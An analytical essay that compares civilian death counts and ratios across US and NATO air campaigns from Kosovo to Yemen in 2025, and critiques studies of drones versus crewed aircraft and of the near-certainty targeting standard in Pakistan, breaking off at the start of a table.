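NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without fighting a ground war, so its aircraft and missiles caused all the deaths counted in Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000). This is still the main field study. Human Rights Watch investigators examined individual attacks and counted only the civilian deaths they could verify. They found about 500 in 90 incidents, while Yugoslav officials had claimed between 1,200 and 5,000.

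NATO used a higher percentage of guided weapons than any force had in an earlier major conflict. Yet between 56% and 60% of the civilian dead were in Kosovo, the province whose people NATO was trying to protect. Most of the incidents there involved attacks on mobile targets or troops in the field. Three incidents, at Korisa, on the road between Djakovica and Decane, and at Luzane, killed between 160 and 199 people, or 32% to 40% of all the civilian dead.

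Human Rights Watch attributed more than half the deaths to attacks on illegitimate or questionable targets, among which it counted Serbian state television, heating plants and bridges. Those deaths resulted from the choice of target, which guidance doesn't improve. A month into the campaign, NATO leaders had widened the target list to include news media and military industry, and moved from eight hours of bombing a day to 24.

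Cluster bombs, which scatter hundreds of small bomblets over a wide area, made up 6% of the munitions NATO dropped (about 1,600 bombs), but Human Rights Watch attributed 90 to 150 civilian deaths to them, or 18% to 30% of the total. US forces stopped using them during the war, but British forces continued. William Arkin, who led Human Rights Watch's damage assessment, thought NATO could have saved lives by banning cluster bombs near people, limiting daylight attacks, and taking more care with mobile targets and target identification. Apart from the cluster bomb ban, these are all changes in how NATO used its weapons.

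Two years after Kosovo, the United States attacked Afghanistan with fewer than half as many bombs and nearly twice the guided share. Conetta's *Operation Enduring Freedom* (2002) nevertheless found more civilian deaths than in Kosovo. In autumn 2002, his *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War* put civilian casualties per bomb above Kosovo's, "probably by a factor of two or three". Since Kosovo's rate was 18 deaths per 1,000 munitions, that implies about 430 to 640 Afghan civilians killed. Press surveys collected by his think tank, the Project on Defense Alternatives, range from "hundreds" to 1,000. At Kosovo's rate, the toll would have been about 215, so the rise looks real even if its size is uncertain.

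Conetta's explanation is mostly about war aims and intelligence. The United States wanted to topple the Taliban government, so it bombed cities as well as front lines. For urban and fleeting targets it relied on untested local informants, and in several reported cases Afghan allies tricked it into bombing their rivals. He thinks that keeping to military sites and battlefields would have greatly reduced the civilian toll, though it would also have taken some pressure off the Taliban. In Kosovo, NATO governments could argue over targets, a restraint that was missing in Afghanistan. France, for example, resisted bombing the Yugoslav Socialist Party building, a strike that planners expected to cause up to 250 civilian casualties in nearby flats.

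### Iraq twice

The two US-led wars against Iraq are more comparable, since largely the same air forces fought the same enemy 12 years apart. Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003) estimated that civilians were about 30% of the Iraqi dead in 2003, and its figures for 1991 give 12% to 15%. The civilian share at least doubled while the guided share of munitions rose tenfold.

But the number of civilians killed hardly changed. Their share of the deaths rose because about 60% fewer Iraqi soldiers died. In 1991 Iraq had some 360,000 troops in the theatre, many of them dug into open desert. In 2003 about 120,000 took part in the fighting, and up to 90% of the men in some units had deserted by early April. When soldiers desert instead of dying in battle, civilians make up a larger share of the dead even though fewer people die overall.

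The counts are uncertain, and Conetta acknowledges that estimates for 1991 disagree. If there were around 8,600 military deaths in that war, instead of his estimate of 20,000 or more, the two wars had the same ratio.

The 2003 figure depends on how Conetta separated fighters in civilian clothes from noncombatants. Staff at one Baghdad hospital, Al Karama, listed 450 of the dead as "probably civilians", but only 135 of them were women or children, who make up about 70% of Iraqis. Conetta assumed that noncombatant men were twice as likely to be killed as women and children because men were more likely to be out in the streets. On that assumption, about 115 noncombatant men would have died along with the 135 women and children. The list had 315 men, so he treated the other 200, or 44% of the 450, as fighters. He applied the same 44% discount to similar cases elsewhere in the city and reduced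 most other hospital counts by 30% to 40%.

The factor of two is a judgment. A factor of three would reduce the number of fighters at Al Karama from 200 to about 141, and a factor of 5.4 would reduce it to zero. But a smaller discount would raise the civilian share for 2003, so this weakness doesn't undermine the finding that the share went up. Iraq Body Count, which tallied press reports without trying to remove fighters in civilian clothes, had a midpoint of about 6,275 civilian deaths, compared with Conetta's 3,750.

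There were about 128 deaths per 1,000 munitions in 2003, against 15 in 1991. Much of this gap arises because one guided bomb can replace many unguided ones. Conetta takes 25 as a cautious figure. If every 25 unguided munitions count as one, the total falls to about 23,300 munitions for 1991 and 20,300 for 2003. The rates become 150 and 185 deaths per 1,000, so the 2003 rate is about a quarter higher rather than eight times higher. The same conversion cuts the gap between Afghanistan and Kosovo from a factor of two or three to between 1.2 and 1.8. The conversion is very rough, since a quarter of the 1991 munitions were cluster bombs, which don't convert in this way. Still, deaths per bomb need some correction of this kind before they are used as evidence against guided weapons.

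Much of the remaining difference comes from the ground war. Conetta counts fewer than 150 brigade-days of ground combat (one brigade fighting for one day) in 1991 and more than 400 in 2003. Over half of the noncombatant deaths in 2003 were in Baghdad, where hospitals filled up as the troops arrived. At one interchange in the south of the city, a US armoured unit destroyed two dozen civilian vehicles, without guided bombs, after militiamen attacked it.

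*The Wages of War* estimates that attacks on about 900 fixed targets, such as headquarters and air defences, killed 450 to 900 people in 2003, soldiers and civilians together, compared with 3,000 to 6,000 killed in attacks on about 2,000 such targets in 1991. That is roughly a third as many deaths per target. Conetta based the lower estimate for 2003 on the reasoning that US planners struck at night and that the Iraqis had already emptied many of the buildings. Neither reason has much to do with more accurate bombs, although guidance does help bombs hit their targets at night.

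Human Rights Watch also sent investigators to Iraq and published *Off Target* in December 2003. It reported that all 50 acknowledged US air strikes on Iraqi leaders failed to kill their intended targets, but killed and injured dozens of civilians. Planners had often located the leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 m. A circle of that radius covers three hectares, enough for many houses in Baghdad, so planners were largely guessing which house to aim at, however accurate the bomb.

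US commanders approved some strikes that they expected to kill many civilians. The *New York Times* reported that planners proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths, and that all were approved. Project on Defense Alternatives quotes a military lawyer who told a 2002 workshop that, depending on a target's importance, he had approved strikes that could have caused some 3,000 civilian casualties and questioned others that risked fewer than 20.

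### Mosul and Raqqa

The campaign against Islamic State comes closest to testing what happens when nearly every bomb is guided. Satellite guidance kits had become cheap and common since Kosovo, and according to a Just Security article by former military officers, the US Air Force rushed more of them into production for this war, partly to reduce civilian harm. US Air Forces Central's yearly summaries add up to about 119,000 munitions from 2014 to 2019, which is consistent with Conetta's total of more than 150,000 US bombs on Iraq and Syria since 2001.

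Airwars estimates that the US-led coalition probably killed between 8,000 and 13,000 civilians. The coalition acknowledged about 1,400. In July 2017 General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, said the campaign had killed 60,000 to 70,000 Islamic State fighters. Combined with the Airwars estimate, his figure gives a ratio of 0.11 to 0.22 civilians killed per fighter, but the fighter count came from the attacker, so the true ratio may well be higher.

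The worst harm came in two sieges. The Associated Press estimated in December 2017 that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians had died in the battle for Mosul, in northern Iraq. It attributed at least 3,200 of those deaths to bombing and shelling by Iraqi and coalition forces, and about as many to Islamic State. In Raqqa, in Syria, Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by coalition air and artillery strikes over four months in 2017. In both cities, Islamic State stopped residents from leaving and fought from among their houses.

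A coalition strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how an accurate weapon can still kill many civilians. The coalition was aiming at snipers, and the building collapsed on civilians sheltering inside. The United States eventually accepted that the strike had killed 105 people.

### Yemen in 2025

That remained the largest toll the United States had accepted from a single strike in recent years, and two strikes on Yemen have since come close to it. In spring 2025, US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks against the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents, nearly as many as in the previous 20 years of US strikes there.

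In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted in its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties 80 deaths in an attack on Ras Isa port, 68 in an attack on a detention centre and five in a strike on a house in Sanaa. Airwars had independently counted at least 84 deaths at the port and three or four at the house. This rare broad agreement between the attacker and independent recorders lends some credit to the recorders' methods in cases where the attacker accepts no deaths.

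Two strikes out of more than 1,000 therefore caused about two thirds of the known deaths. Without them the toll would be about 76. The three worst incidents in Kosovo had a similar but smaller effect. Because a campaign's civilian toll can depend so heavily on a few decisions, differences between campaigns' averages are partly due to luck, and an air force could be careful in 99 strikes out of 100 and still have a bad record.

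Most of the people killed at the port worked there. The bombs hit the targets the planners had chosen, and more accurate bombs would have killed much the same people.

Nobody has published a count of dead Houthi fighters. US Central Command said in late April 2025 that it had killed "hundreds". If that means anything from 200 to 900, the ratio of civilians to fighters killed is between about 0.25 and 1.1, a range too wide to be useful. Kosovo is a rough comparison because NATO also fought there only from the air. It flew about 14,000 strikes and killed about 36 civilians per 1,000 strikes, compared with up to 224 in Yemen, or 76 without the two worst strikes. But a "strike" can be one bomb or several, and the two militaries may not have counted them the same way.

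### Back to the Second World War and beyond

Over a longer period, the case for guided weapons looks better. Destroying a target takes about 2% as many weapons as in the Vietnam War, according to Conetta, who is skeptical of the technology's reputation. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the political scientist Guenter Lewy, who attributed a quarter of Vietnamese civilian deaths to air attack and the rest, more than 440,000, to fighting on land and at sea. That implies nearly 150,000 deaths from the air. Project on Defense Alternatives estimates about 10,000 noncombatant deaths from all causes in all the US wars from 1991 to early 2004 combined.

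Guidance alone does not explain a fall that large. The later wars were also shorter and smaller, and air forces had changed their aims. In the Second World War, British and American bombers deliberately set fire to whole cities, and better accuracy would not have spared people they meant to hit.

Research on interstate wars since the nineteenth century seems to show the opposite trend. According to figures from the political scientist Charli Carpenter, reported in Mother Jones, collateral damage killed an average of 84 civilians a year between 1823 and 1900 and 1,688 a year since 1990. The average since 1990 is also higher than that for 1945 to 1989, even though interstate wars have become rarer.

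Part of the rise may come from governments relabelling deliberate killings as collateral deaths, since they now face much more blame for killing civilians deliberately. Nineteenth-century artillery and rifles also killed fewer bystanders than any bomb does, guided or not. The world's population has grown roughly fivefold since the middle of that century, and adjusting for that alone would reduce the twentyfold rise to about fourfold. Carpenter's figures don't separate guided from unguided weapons, so they can't show whether guided bombs did better or worse than unguided ones would have. But they are evidence against the idea that collateral deaths have fallen as weapons improved.

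### What else changed between the wars

The campaigns differed in more than their weapons, and the other differences were often large enough to outweigh the effect of guidance. Terrain matters because a bomb that misses a trench in the Kuwaiti desert usually hits sand, while one that misses its target in Mosul can hit people living nearby. Target type matters because crews may have only minutes to judge a moving convoy, and the officers writing in Just Security accept that civilians are at greatest risk when there is little time to deliberate. They add that an enemy who wears no uniform and stays among civilians makes every step of targeting harder.

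They also warn that many of the precautions US forces developed against insurgents would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, which could jam or deceive the sensors those precautions depend on. The number of strikes would also leave less time for each. None of the six campaigns in the table was a war of that kind, so even a clear downward trend across them would be weak evidence about such a war.

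City fighting probably explains more of the differences than any other factor. It accounts for much of the harm in Iraq in 2003 and for the worst of it in the war against Islamic State. A fair comparison would therefore compare guided bombs in a city with unguided bombs in the same city, or with an infantry assault using artillery, but no two campaigns in the table allow this.

War aims are harder to classify. Conetta argues that the 2003 war killed as many civilians as the 1991 war mainly because the coalition set out to overthrow a government, not just to push an army out of Kuwait. He says this does not show that precision weapons failed. They may have allowed a much more ambitious war with a similar number of civilian deaths, although he notes that Iraq's army in 2003 was half its 1991 size and much weaker, partly because of years of sanctions that were themselves harmful.

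If the weapons did not influence the aims, an analyst should adjust for the aims, and guided bombs then compare fairly well. But Conetta suspects that the weapons encouraged the aims, and he warns that low-casualty war will not arrive if objectives "escalate in tandem" with the new capabilities. If he is right, adjusting for aims removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Comparing the 1991 and 2003 wars can't settle whether he is, because many other things changed American aims in Iraq in those 12 years, including the attacks of 11 September 2001.

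## Drones compared with crewed aircraft

Whole wars differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a weapon. Comparing drones with crewed aircraft is a narrower test, because both can fire the same guided missiles. What differs is that a drone can watch a target for hours and that its crew sits far away. (The drones here are large ones such as the Predator and the Reaper, not the short-range drones common in Ukraine.)

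Most of the public evidence comes from Pakistan and Yemen. The CIA began drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in June 2004, and in Yemen it operated alongside the US military. The US government said little about either campaign for years, so private groups counted the casualties.

### Three counts of the same strikes

Three groups kept the most widely cited tallies: the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit; the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank; and Long War Journal, a project of another Washington think tank. All three worked mainly from news reports. *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* (Singh 2013) compared their methods. Later that year, Singh updated the numbers for Pakistan in *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People*, published in The New Republic, and for Yemen in a new version of the meta-study.

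| Count, late 2013 | Pakistan: civilians | Pakistan: all deaths | Civilian share | Yemen: civilians | Yemen: all deaths | Civilian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New America | 258–307 | 2,065–3,404 | 8–15% | 64–66 | 678–885 | 7–10% |
| Long War Journal | 153 | 2,708 | 6% | 84 | 473 | 18% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 407–926 | 2,525–3,613 | 11–37% | 44–106 | 557–860 | 5–19% |

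The Bureau's ranges for the civilian share of deaths are wide partly because each end pairs a low estimate with a high one. For Pakistan, the 11% is the lowest civilian count divided by the highest death count, and the 37% is the highest civilian count divided by the lowest death count. Dividing lowest by lowest and highest by highest gives a likelier range of 16% to 26% for Pakistan and 8% to 12% for Yemen. Pakistan's range equals 0.19 to 0.34 civilians per combatant, if everyone the Bureau did not list as a civilian was a combatant. Long War Journal's ratio is 0.06.

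The groups disagree much more about how many of the dead were civilians than about how many people died. For Pakistan in 2011, Long War Journal counted 435 deaths, including 30 civilians, and the Bureau counted 447 to 660, including 52 to 146 civilians. Researchers at Columbia Law School reviewed the news reports behind the Long War Journal, Bureau and New America counts for that year and found 72 to 155 civilian deaths. They concluded that New America and Long War Journal had consistently underestimated the possible number of civilian deaths.

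The counts depend heavily on how each group treats the word "militant". New America counted the dead as militants when at least two news reports called them that and the other reports used a neutral word such as "people". Reporters could seldom reach the tribal areas, and many took the label from unnamed officials, so much of the combatant count came from the attacker's side. Roggio, who presents Long War Journal's data in *Pakistan Strikes*, accepts that exact numbers are hard to know. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism included only strikes that two or more credible sources had reported, but it warns in *Pakistan* that nobody knows the status of many people whom the press recorded merely as militants.

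New America also put 196 to 330 of the dead in Pakistan into an "unknown" category. If all of them were civilians, its civilian share would be about 19% to 22%, within the Bureau's likelier range. Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign* separately counted 1,372 deaths in 144 strikes up to June 2010, of which 68 were clearly civilians and 206 were unknown, so the civilian share was anywhere from 5% to 20%.

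In Yemen the order changes, and Long War Journal has close to the highest share, possibly because it counted "airstrikes" in general. That would include a 2009 US cruise missile attack that killed 41 civilians, while the Bureau's column covers only drones.

The Bureau stopped tracking in 2019, and Airwars has preserved its totals. Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan* gives 2,515 to 4,026 deaths in 430 strikes, including 424 to 969 civilians. The civilian share is 17% to 24%, dividing the low estimate by the low and the high by the high. On the same basis, Airwars' *Strikes in Yemen* gives a share of 16% to 17%, with 174 to 225 civilians among 1,020 to 1,384 dead, but those totals also include other kinds of US attack.

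### The official count

The US government published its own totals on 1 July 2016 in the *Summary of Information Regarded U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Officials counted 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By this count, 2% to 5% of those killed were civilians. ODNI acknowledged that non-governmental estimates for the same years ranged from just over 200 civilian deaths to slightly more than 900.

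ODNI explained the gap mainly by saying that the government had secret intelligence, for example about who gave orders inside an armed group, showing that some people others counted as civilians were fighters. It also said that terrorist groups planted false stories in the local press. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody outside the government can check them because ODNI gave no breakdown by strike, year or country. Its definition of a combatant also includes anyone the United States could lawfully target in "national self-defense", a broader category than members of armed groups.

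Woods (2016), who founded the Bureau's drone project, named two attacks whose victims seem to be missing from the official count. A 2011 drone strike on a tribal meeting in Pakistan killed at least 35 civilians, and the 2009 cruise missile attack in Yemen killed 41. Those 76 deaths exceed the official minimum for all 473 strikes and equal two thirds of the maximum. The Bureau estimated that strikes killed 256 civilians in Pakistan and 124 in Yemen over the same seven years.

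The release is also a poor measure of drones alone. It covered crewed air strikes and special forces raids too, according to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016). The next release, for 2016, listed one non-combatant death in 53 strikes, and Just Security reported that officials had found no conflict with credible outside reporting. So the official and outside counts agreed once there were few civilian deaths to count.

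### Drones and jets in Afghanistan

These totals don't show whether crewed aircraft would have done better or worse. The most direct test comes from Afghanistan, where drones and crewed aircraft flew in the same war. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes* (2013) summarises a journal article by Sarah Holewinski, who ran that organisation, and Larry Lewis, an analyst who advised the US military. Lewis used classified data on air engagements from mid-2010 to mid-2011, their peak. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft.

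This is a rate per engagement, not a civilian-to-combatant ratio, and drones can have a higher rate than crewed aircraft but the same ratio. Suppose crewed aircraft carry out 1,000 engagements and drones carry out 100. If each type kills one civilian in each of 10 engagements and 200 fighters in all, the drones' rate is ten times higher, but both have a ratio of 0.05. This could happen if crewed aircraft often fired to pin down or scare off an enemy without killing anyone.

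This would explain the whole gap only if drones killed ten times as many fighters per engagement as jets did. That seems unlikely given how small their missiles were, so at least part of the difference in Lewis's data probably reflects a difference in the civilian casualty ratio.

A drone can also stay overhead after an attack, when a jet has usually left, so analysts may have spotted a larger share of drones' victims than of jets'. Lewis and Holewinski found that troops who visited strike sites sometimes contradicted official assessments that no civilian had been harmed. Because the data are classified, outsiders can't check how many incidents the figure of ten is based on, or whether commanders gave the two kinds of aircraft similar missions.

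Despite those doubts, this is the best comparison available. The aircraft fought the same enemy in the same year, after General Stanley McChrystal had pressed all his forces to reduce civilian harm. Lewis and Holewinski attribute the difference to people and procedures. Drone operators and analysts had less training in avoiding civilian harm than the crews of piloted aircraft, saw the ground through a narrow camera view (the "soda straw"), and often worked in separate places. In Popular Science's *What's next for the drone war?*, Lewis criticises officials for talking about "platform and not process".

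The political scientist Charli Carpenter made a related argument about training on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, suggesting that the CIA staff who flew some drones had no training in the laws of war. This can't explain much of the gap Lewis found, because he used military strike data.

If training and procedures caused the tenfold difference, it is specific to Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, and better-trained crews could have narrowed it since. It still counts against the claim that drones inherently spare civilians, because those drone crews had cameras and could stay over a target for a long time, yet did worse than crewed aircraft.

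### Drones outside war zones and jets in Iraq and Syria

Three years later, Zenko and Wolf of the Council on Foreign Relations compared whole campaigns in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* For drones, they used US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and averaged the three groups' counts of civilian deaths. For crewed aircraft, they used the air wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, with United Nations figures for civilian deaths in Afghanistan and the average of the Pentagon's and Airwars' counts for Iraq and Syria. They concluded that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft, and their article in *Foreign Policy* put the figure at 35.

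Barela and Plaw (2016), in *The Precision of Drones*, criticized Zenko and Wolf's calculation on three points. First, it counted bombs and missiles in Iraq and Syria but strikes everywhere else, and one strike can involve several missiles. Airwars listed 44,402 munitions in 12,896 coalition strikes, or 3.4 per strike. Second, it averaged in a very low official count for Iraq and Syria only. The Pentagon acknowledged 35 civilian deaths there at the time and Airwars counted 1,118, so averaging the two nearly halved the total, to 577. Third, the drone figures went back to 2009, but the war in Iraq and Syria began in August 2014.

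Correcting these problems one at a time shows how much each matters. The third row shows Barela and Plaw's figure converted at 3.4 munitions per strike.

| Version of the comparison | Iraq and Syria, one civilian death per | Drone campaigns, one civilian death per | Drone rate divided by Iraq and Syria rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zenko and Wolf's inputs | 72 munitions | 1.6 strikes | 45 |
| Without the Pentagon's count | 37 munitions | 1.6 strikes | 23 |
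| Munitions converted to strikes | 11 strikes | 1.6 strikes | 7 |
| August 2014 to June 2016 only | 10 strikes | 15 strikes | 0.7 |

(The first row is higher than the published 35, probably because it leaves out Afghanistan.)

The comparison depends most on which years are included. Civilian deaths per drone strike had fallen steeply since 2009, so drones killed fewer civilians per strike while both campaigns were running. Barela and Plaw describe the rate in Iraq and Syria as 33% higher, but by their figures, 0.099 deaths per strike against 0.067 for drones, it was 49% higher, and the drone rate was 33% lower.

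Their result is fragile, however, because it rests on an average of 8.7 civilian deaths in 130 drone strikes, and five more deaths would have reversed it. In December 2013, eight months before their period starts, a single US strike on a wedding convoy in Yemen killed 12 men. The figures for Iraq and Syria also got worse soon after their data end. In July 2016, a month later, air strikes near the Syrian city of Manbij killed between 73 and 212 civilians, by Airwars' estimate.

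More accurate calculations wouldn't isolate the effect of the aircraft, because the two sets of campaigns differed in many other ways. In Iraq and Syria, Islamic State held territory and massed its forces along fronts, while the people the CIA was hunting in Pakistan lived among civilians. Woods adds that many of the CIA's targets were senior commanders, and the laws of war allow an attacker to accept more civilian deaths for a more valuable target. The rules also differed, with international forces in Afghanistan mostly ending the bombing of buildings and urban areas from 2008, while more than 60% of CIA strikes in Pakistan hit domestic buildings. Barela and Plaw noted in Just Security that researchers may find it easier to identify dead civilians away from a battlefield, which would make drones look worse than they were.

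Carpenter also objected to the comparison on legal grounds. She argued that outside an armed conflict, even the people the United States meant to kill were civilians suspected of crimes. On that view, almost everyone who died in such strikes was a civilian, so the ratio has no meaning in those cases.

Zenko and Wolf thought misidentification was the most likely cause of the gap. Woods gives an example of how little even long surveillance can reveal. Before a 2015 strike, US forces watched a building for hundreds of hours without learning that the aid worker Warren Weinstein was inside.

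### 119 civilians and 45,000 fighters

Zenko's *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (November 2016) avoids mixing sources by using official figures for both kinds of strike. By then the US military had acknowledged 119 civilian deaths in 12,354 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and a general had said the campaign had taken 45,000 enemies "off the battlefield". The civilian deaths come to about 0.01 per strike. The midpoint of ODNI's figures for counterterrorism strikes is 0.19 per strike, about 20 times as high.

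The gap in civilians killed per fighter killed is smaller, about 14 times, because ODNI's strikes also killed more fighters each. But this comparison uses an official ratio for Iraq and Syria of 0.0026, or one civilian for every 378 fighters. Zenko called such claims "simply unbelievable" in a war where fighters used civilian buildings and reportedly human shields. Dividing Airwars' civilian estimate for the whole war by the US claim of fighters killed gives a ratio of 0.11 to 0.22, 40 to 80 times higher than the official one.

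Both official numbers are weak. The military was slow to acknowledge civilian deaths. By mid-2016 it had accepted 41 in Iraq and Syria, about 3% of the 1,422 that Airwars had counted. ODNI's count for the drone campaigns was between a quarter and a half of independent counts. The difference between the official numbers therefore mostly reflects how much more readily one part of the government had admitted deaths than the other. The 45,000 people described as "off the battlefield" were also not necessarily all dead.

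Strike counts are also a problem, because US Central Command's definition allows many attacks in one area to count as one strike. On 22 November 2015, a series of gun runs by A-10 aircraft that destroyed 283 oil trucks was counted as a single strike.

The ratio avoids that problem, but miscounting the dead can still distort it. For Pakistan, the trackers' figures give a ratio of 0.06 to 0.34. For the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, fought mostly with crewed aircraft, the range is 0.11 to 0.22. The second range falls entirely within the first, even though that war included the sieges of Mosul and Raqqa. So the published counts don't establish that either kind of aircraft had the lower ratio.

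### Comparisons within one war

A second comparison within one country, by Barela and Plaw, uses the Bureau's case-by-case list of US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015. Drones carried out 91 of the 135 strikes and caused 14 of at least 60 civilian deaths, or 0.15 deaths per strike. Crewed aircraft caused 1.05 deaths per strike, about seven times as many.

Nearly all the civilian deaths attributed to crewed aircraft come from one attack in October 2015, when an AC-130 gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. If the Bureau's list used that toll, crewed aircraft killed only about four civilians in their other 43 strikes, or 0.09 per strike, which is a lower rate than for drones. Kunduz belongs in the comparison because disasters are part of the harm a weapon does to civilians, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they happen. The list also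 looks incomplete, because the coalition's air commander counted 411 international air strikes in Afghanistan that year.

Woods noted that, by United Nations figures, international forces killed one civilian for every 11 air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014. ODNI's figures imply one for every four to seven strikes outside the war zones. This rough comparison suggests that the covert campaigns were somewhat more dangerous per strike even on the government's count, but by a factor of about two rather than thirty.

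Studies of a wider range of weapons don't settle the question either. *The Weapons That Kill Civilians* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2009) used Iraq Body Count's records to sort some 60,000 Iraqi civilian deaths between 2003 and 2008 by weapon. Air attacks that killed any civilians killed 17 on average, about as many as suicide bombers on foot. Among air attack victims of known sex, 46% were female, and among those of known age, 39% were children. These figures suggest that air attacks harmed whoever was nearby, since women and children were rarely fighters.

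But Hicks and her colleagues counted only events in which a civilian died, and they counted no combatants. An air force that hit 100 empty bunkers and one crowded house would have the same average death toll as one that hit only the house. They also did not separate drones from jets, or guided bombs from unguided ones. Their work is good evidence that air attacks that kill civilians tend to kill many at once, but it gives neither a ratio of civilian to combatant deaths nor a rate of civilian deaths per strike.

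A better-controlled study would match drone and crewed strikes by target, place, time and rules of attack, and would check the results on the ground. The US military has most of the records needed. *The New White House Drone Report*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticizes the official 2016 release for containing no comparison between drones and crewed aircraft.

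CSIS also doubted that crewed aircraft were a realistic alternative in Pakistan, because sending them would have caused a far worse confrontation with the Pakistani government. Without drones, it argued, the United States would have had no way to hit those targets. If that is right, the United States would not otherwise have carried out most of the 430 strikes, and the 424 to 969 civilian deaths counted by the Bureau were additional to those that would have occurred without drones, however low the ratio. The exception would be places that Pakistan's own forces would have attacked instead.

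The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Get the data* (2014) applied the method for tracking drone strikes to Pakistani military air strikes in the same tribal region between December 2013 and June 2014. In the first entry, strikes on the town of Mir Ali killed 40 to 70 people, including 4 to 70 civilians.

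## What happened when the rules changed and the weapons did not

Drones and crewed aircraft flew under different rules against different enemies, so comparing them can't show whether the aircraft or the rules made the difference. A rule change partway through a campaign is closer to an experiment. The air force, aircraft, missiles and country stay the same, so a sudden change in civilian deaths is more likely to come from the rules than from the weapons.

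But commanders usually tighten the rules after a run of bad strikes, so the timing of a rule change isn't random. A more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one even if the rules stay the same, an effect called regression to the mean. Intelligence, the enemy and the war on the ground also keep changing. A new rule can change the number of strikes or how many civilians each strike kills.

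### The near-certainty standard in Pakistan

President Obama announced the near-certainty standard in his May 2013 speech. Under it, officials could approve a strike outside declared war zones only if the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture was not feasible, and they were nearly certain that they had the right target and that no civilian would be harmed. The Bush administration had required only "reasonable certainty", which left room for some civilian deaths. In the model of a strike set out earlier, the stricter standard lowers both the fraction of strikes that hit a wrong target and the number of bystanders killed in each strike on a right one.

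In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to measure the rule's effect in Pakistan, using the midpoint of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's low and high counts for each strike. They report 351 strikes, but the strikes in their summary table add up to 430, which is also the Bureau's total. They set the rule's start at July 2011 because former officials told them that the government had begun applying it 18 to 30 months before the speech.

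Before that date, combatants made up an average of 69% of the people killed in a strike, and afterwards 95%. These averages give a strike that kills two people the same weight as one that kills 80. Adding up all the deaths gives a smaller improvement. Before July 2011 the strikes killed 2,256 people, 607 of them civilians, which is a ratio of 0.37 civilians per combatant. Afterwards they killed 1,014 people, 90 of them civilians, a ratio of 0.10. (This again treats everyone the Bureau did not list as a civilian as a combatant.)

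Civilian deaths fell from 11.9 to 1.7 a month, partly because strikes fell from 5.2 to 3.2 a month. But most of the fall came from a drop in civilian deaths per strike, from 2.3 to 0.5. At the old rate, 3.2 strikes a month would still have killed about 7.3 civilians. Combatant deaths per strike fell only from 6.3 to 5.5.

### Was there a sudden drop?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a rule from a trend that was already under way. Raman and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to every pupil who scores below 50 in a test. Pupils who scored 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so a gap in their later results probably comes from the lessons. In this study the threshold is a date. The method fits one straight line to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after, and measures the gap between the two lines at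 that date:

deaths in month t = a + b·t + J·D + c·(t × D) + error

Here t is the number of months since July 2011, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The slopes allow for a different trend on each side, so J captures only the sudden jump. The researchers also choose a bandwidth, which is the number of months included on each side. A wider bandwidth uses more data but relies more heavily on the trends being straight.

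| Outcome | Jump, narrow bandwidth (16–22 months) | Robust p-value | Jump, 48-month bandwidth | Robust p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian deaths per month | −12.6 | 0.07 | −8.5 | 0.14 |
| Combatant share of deaths | +0.20 | 0.09 | +0.12 | 0.15 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 0.23 |

A p-value of 0.07 means that, if there were no real jump, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Raman and colleagues also report smaller p-values, several below the usual 5% cut-off. But none of the robust p-values, which allow for uncertainty in the method's correction for curved trends, is below 5%.

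The choice of date is a bigger problem. The officials' recollections narrowed the start only to a period of about a year, from late 2010 to late 2011. To confirm the month, the researchers searched for the most abrupt change in the civilian death figures, found it in July 2011, with a margin of error from May to August, and then measured the drop at that point. Such a search will find a sharp break even in a series that merely fluctuates around a falling trend, and the usual p-values don't correct for the search. For example, someone who tests 12 unrelated dates at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The real distortion is smaller because neighbouring months share most of their data, but it still weakens results that were already borderline.

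In March 2011, four months before the cut-off, a drone strike on a tribal meeting killed at least 35 civilians. The method gives the most weight to the months nearest the cut-off, so this one strike may account for a good part of the estimated jump.

Monthly civilian deaths equal the number of strikes times the deaths per strike, so if the monthly figure jumped, at least one of those two should have jumped as well. Raman and colleagues found no jump in the number of strikes and took this as evidence that the change happened within each strike. But they found no jump in civilian deaths per strike either. Average deaths per strike did differ significantly before and after July 2011, but a steady decline would produce the same result.

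Splitting their totals at both July 2011 and the May 2013 speech shows that the decline had several steps.

| Strikes in Pakistan | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians per strike | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
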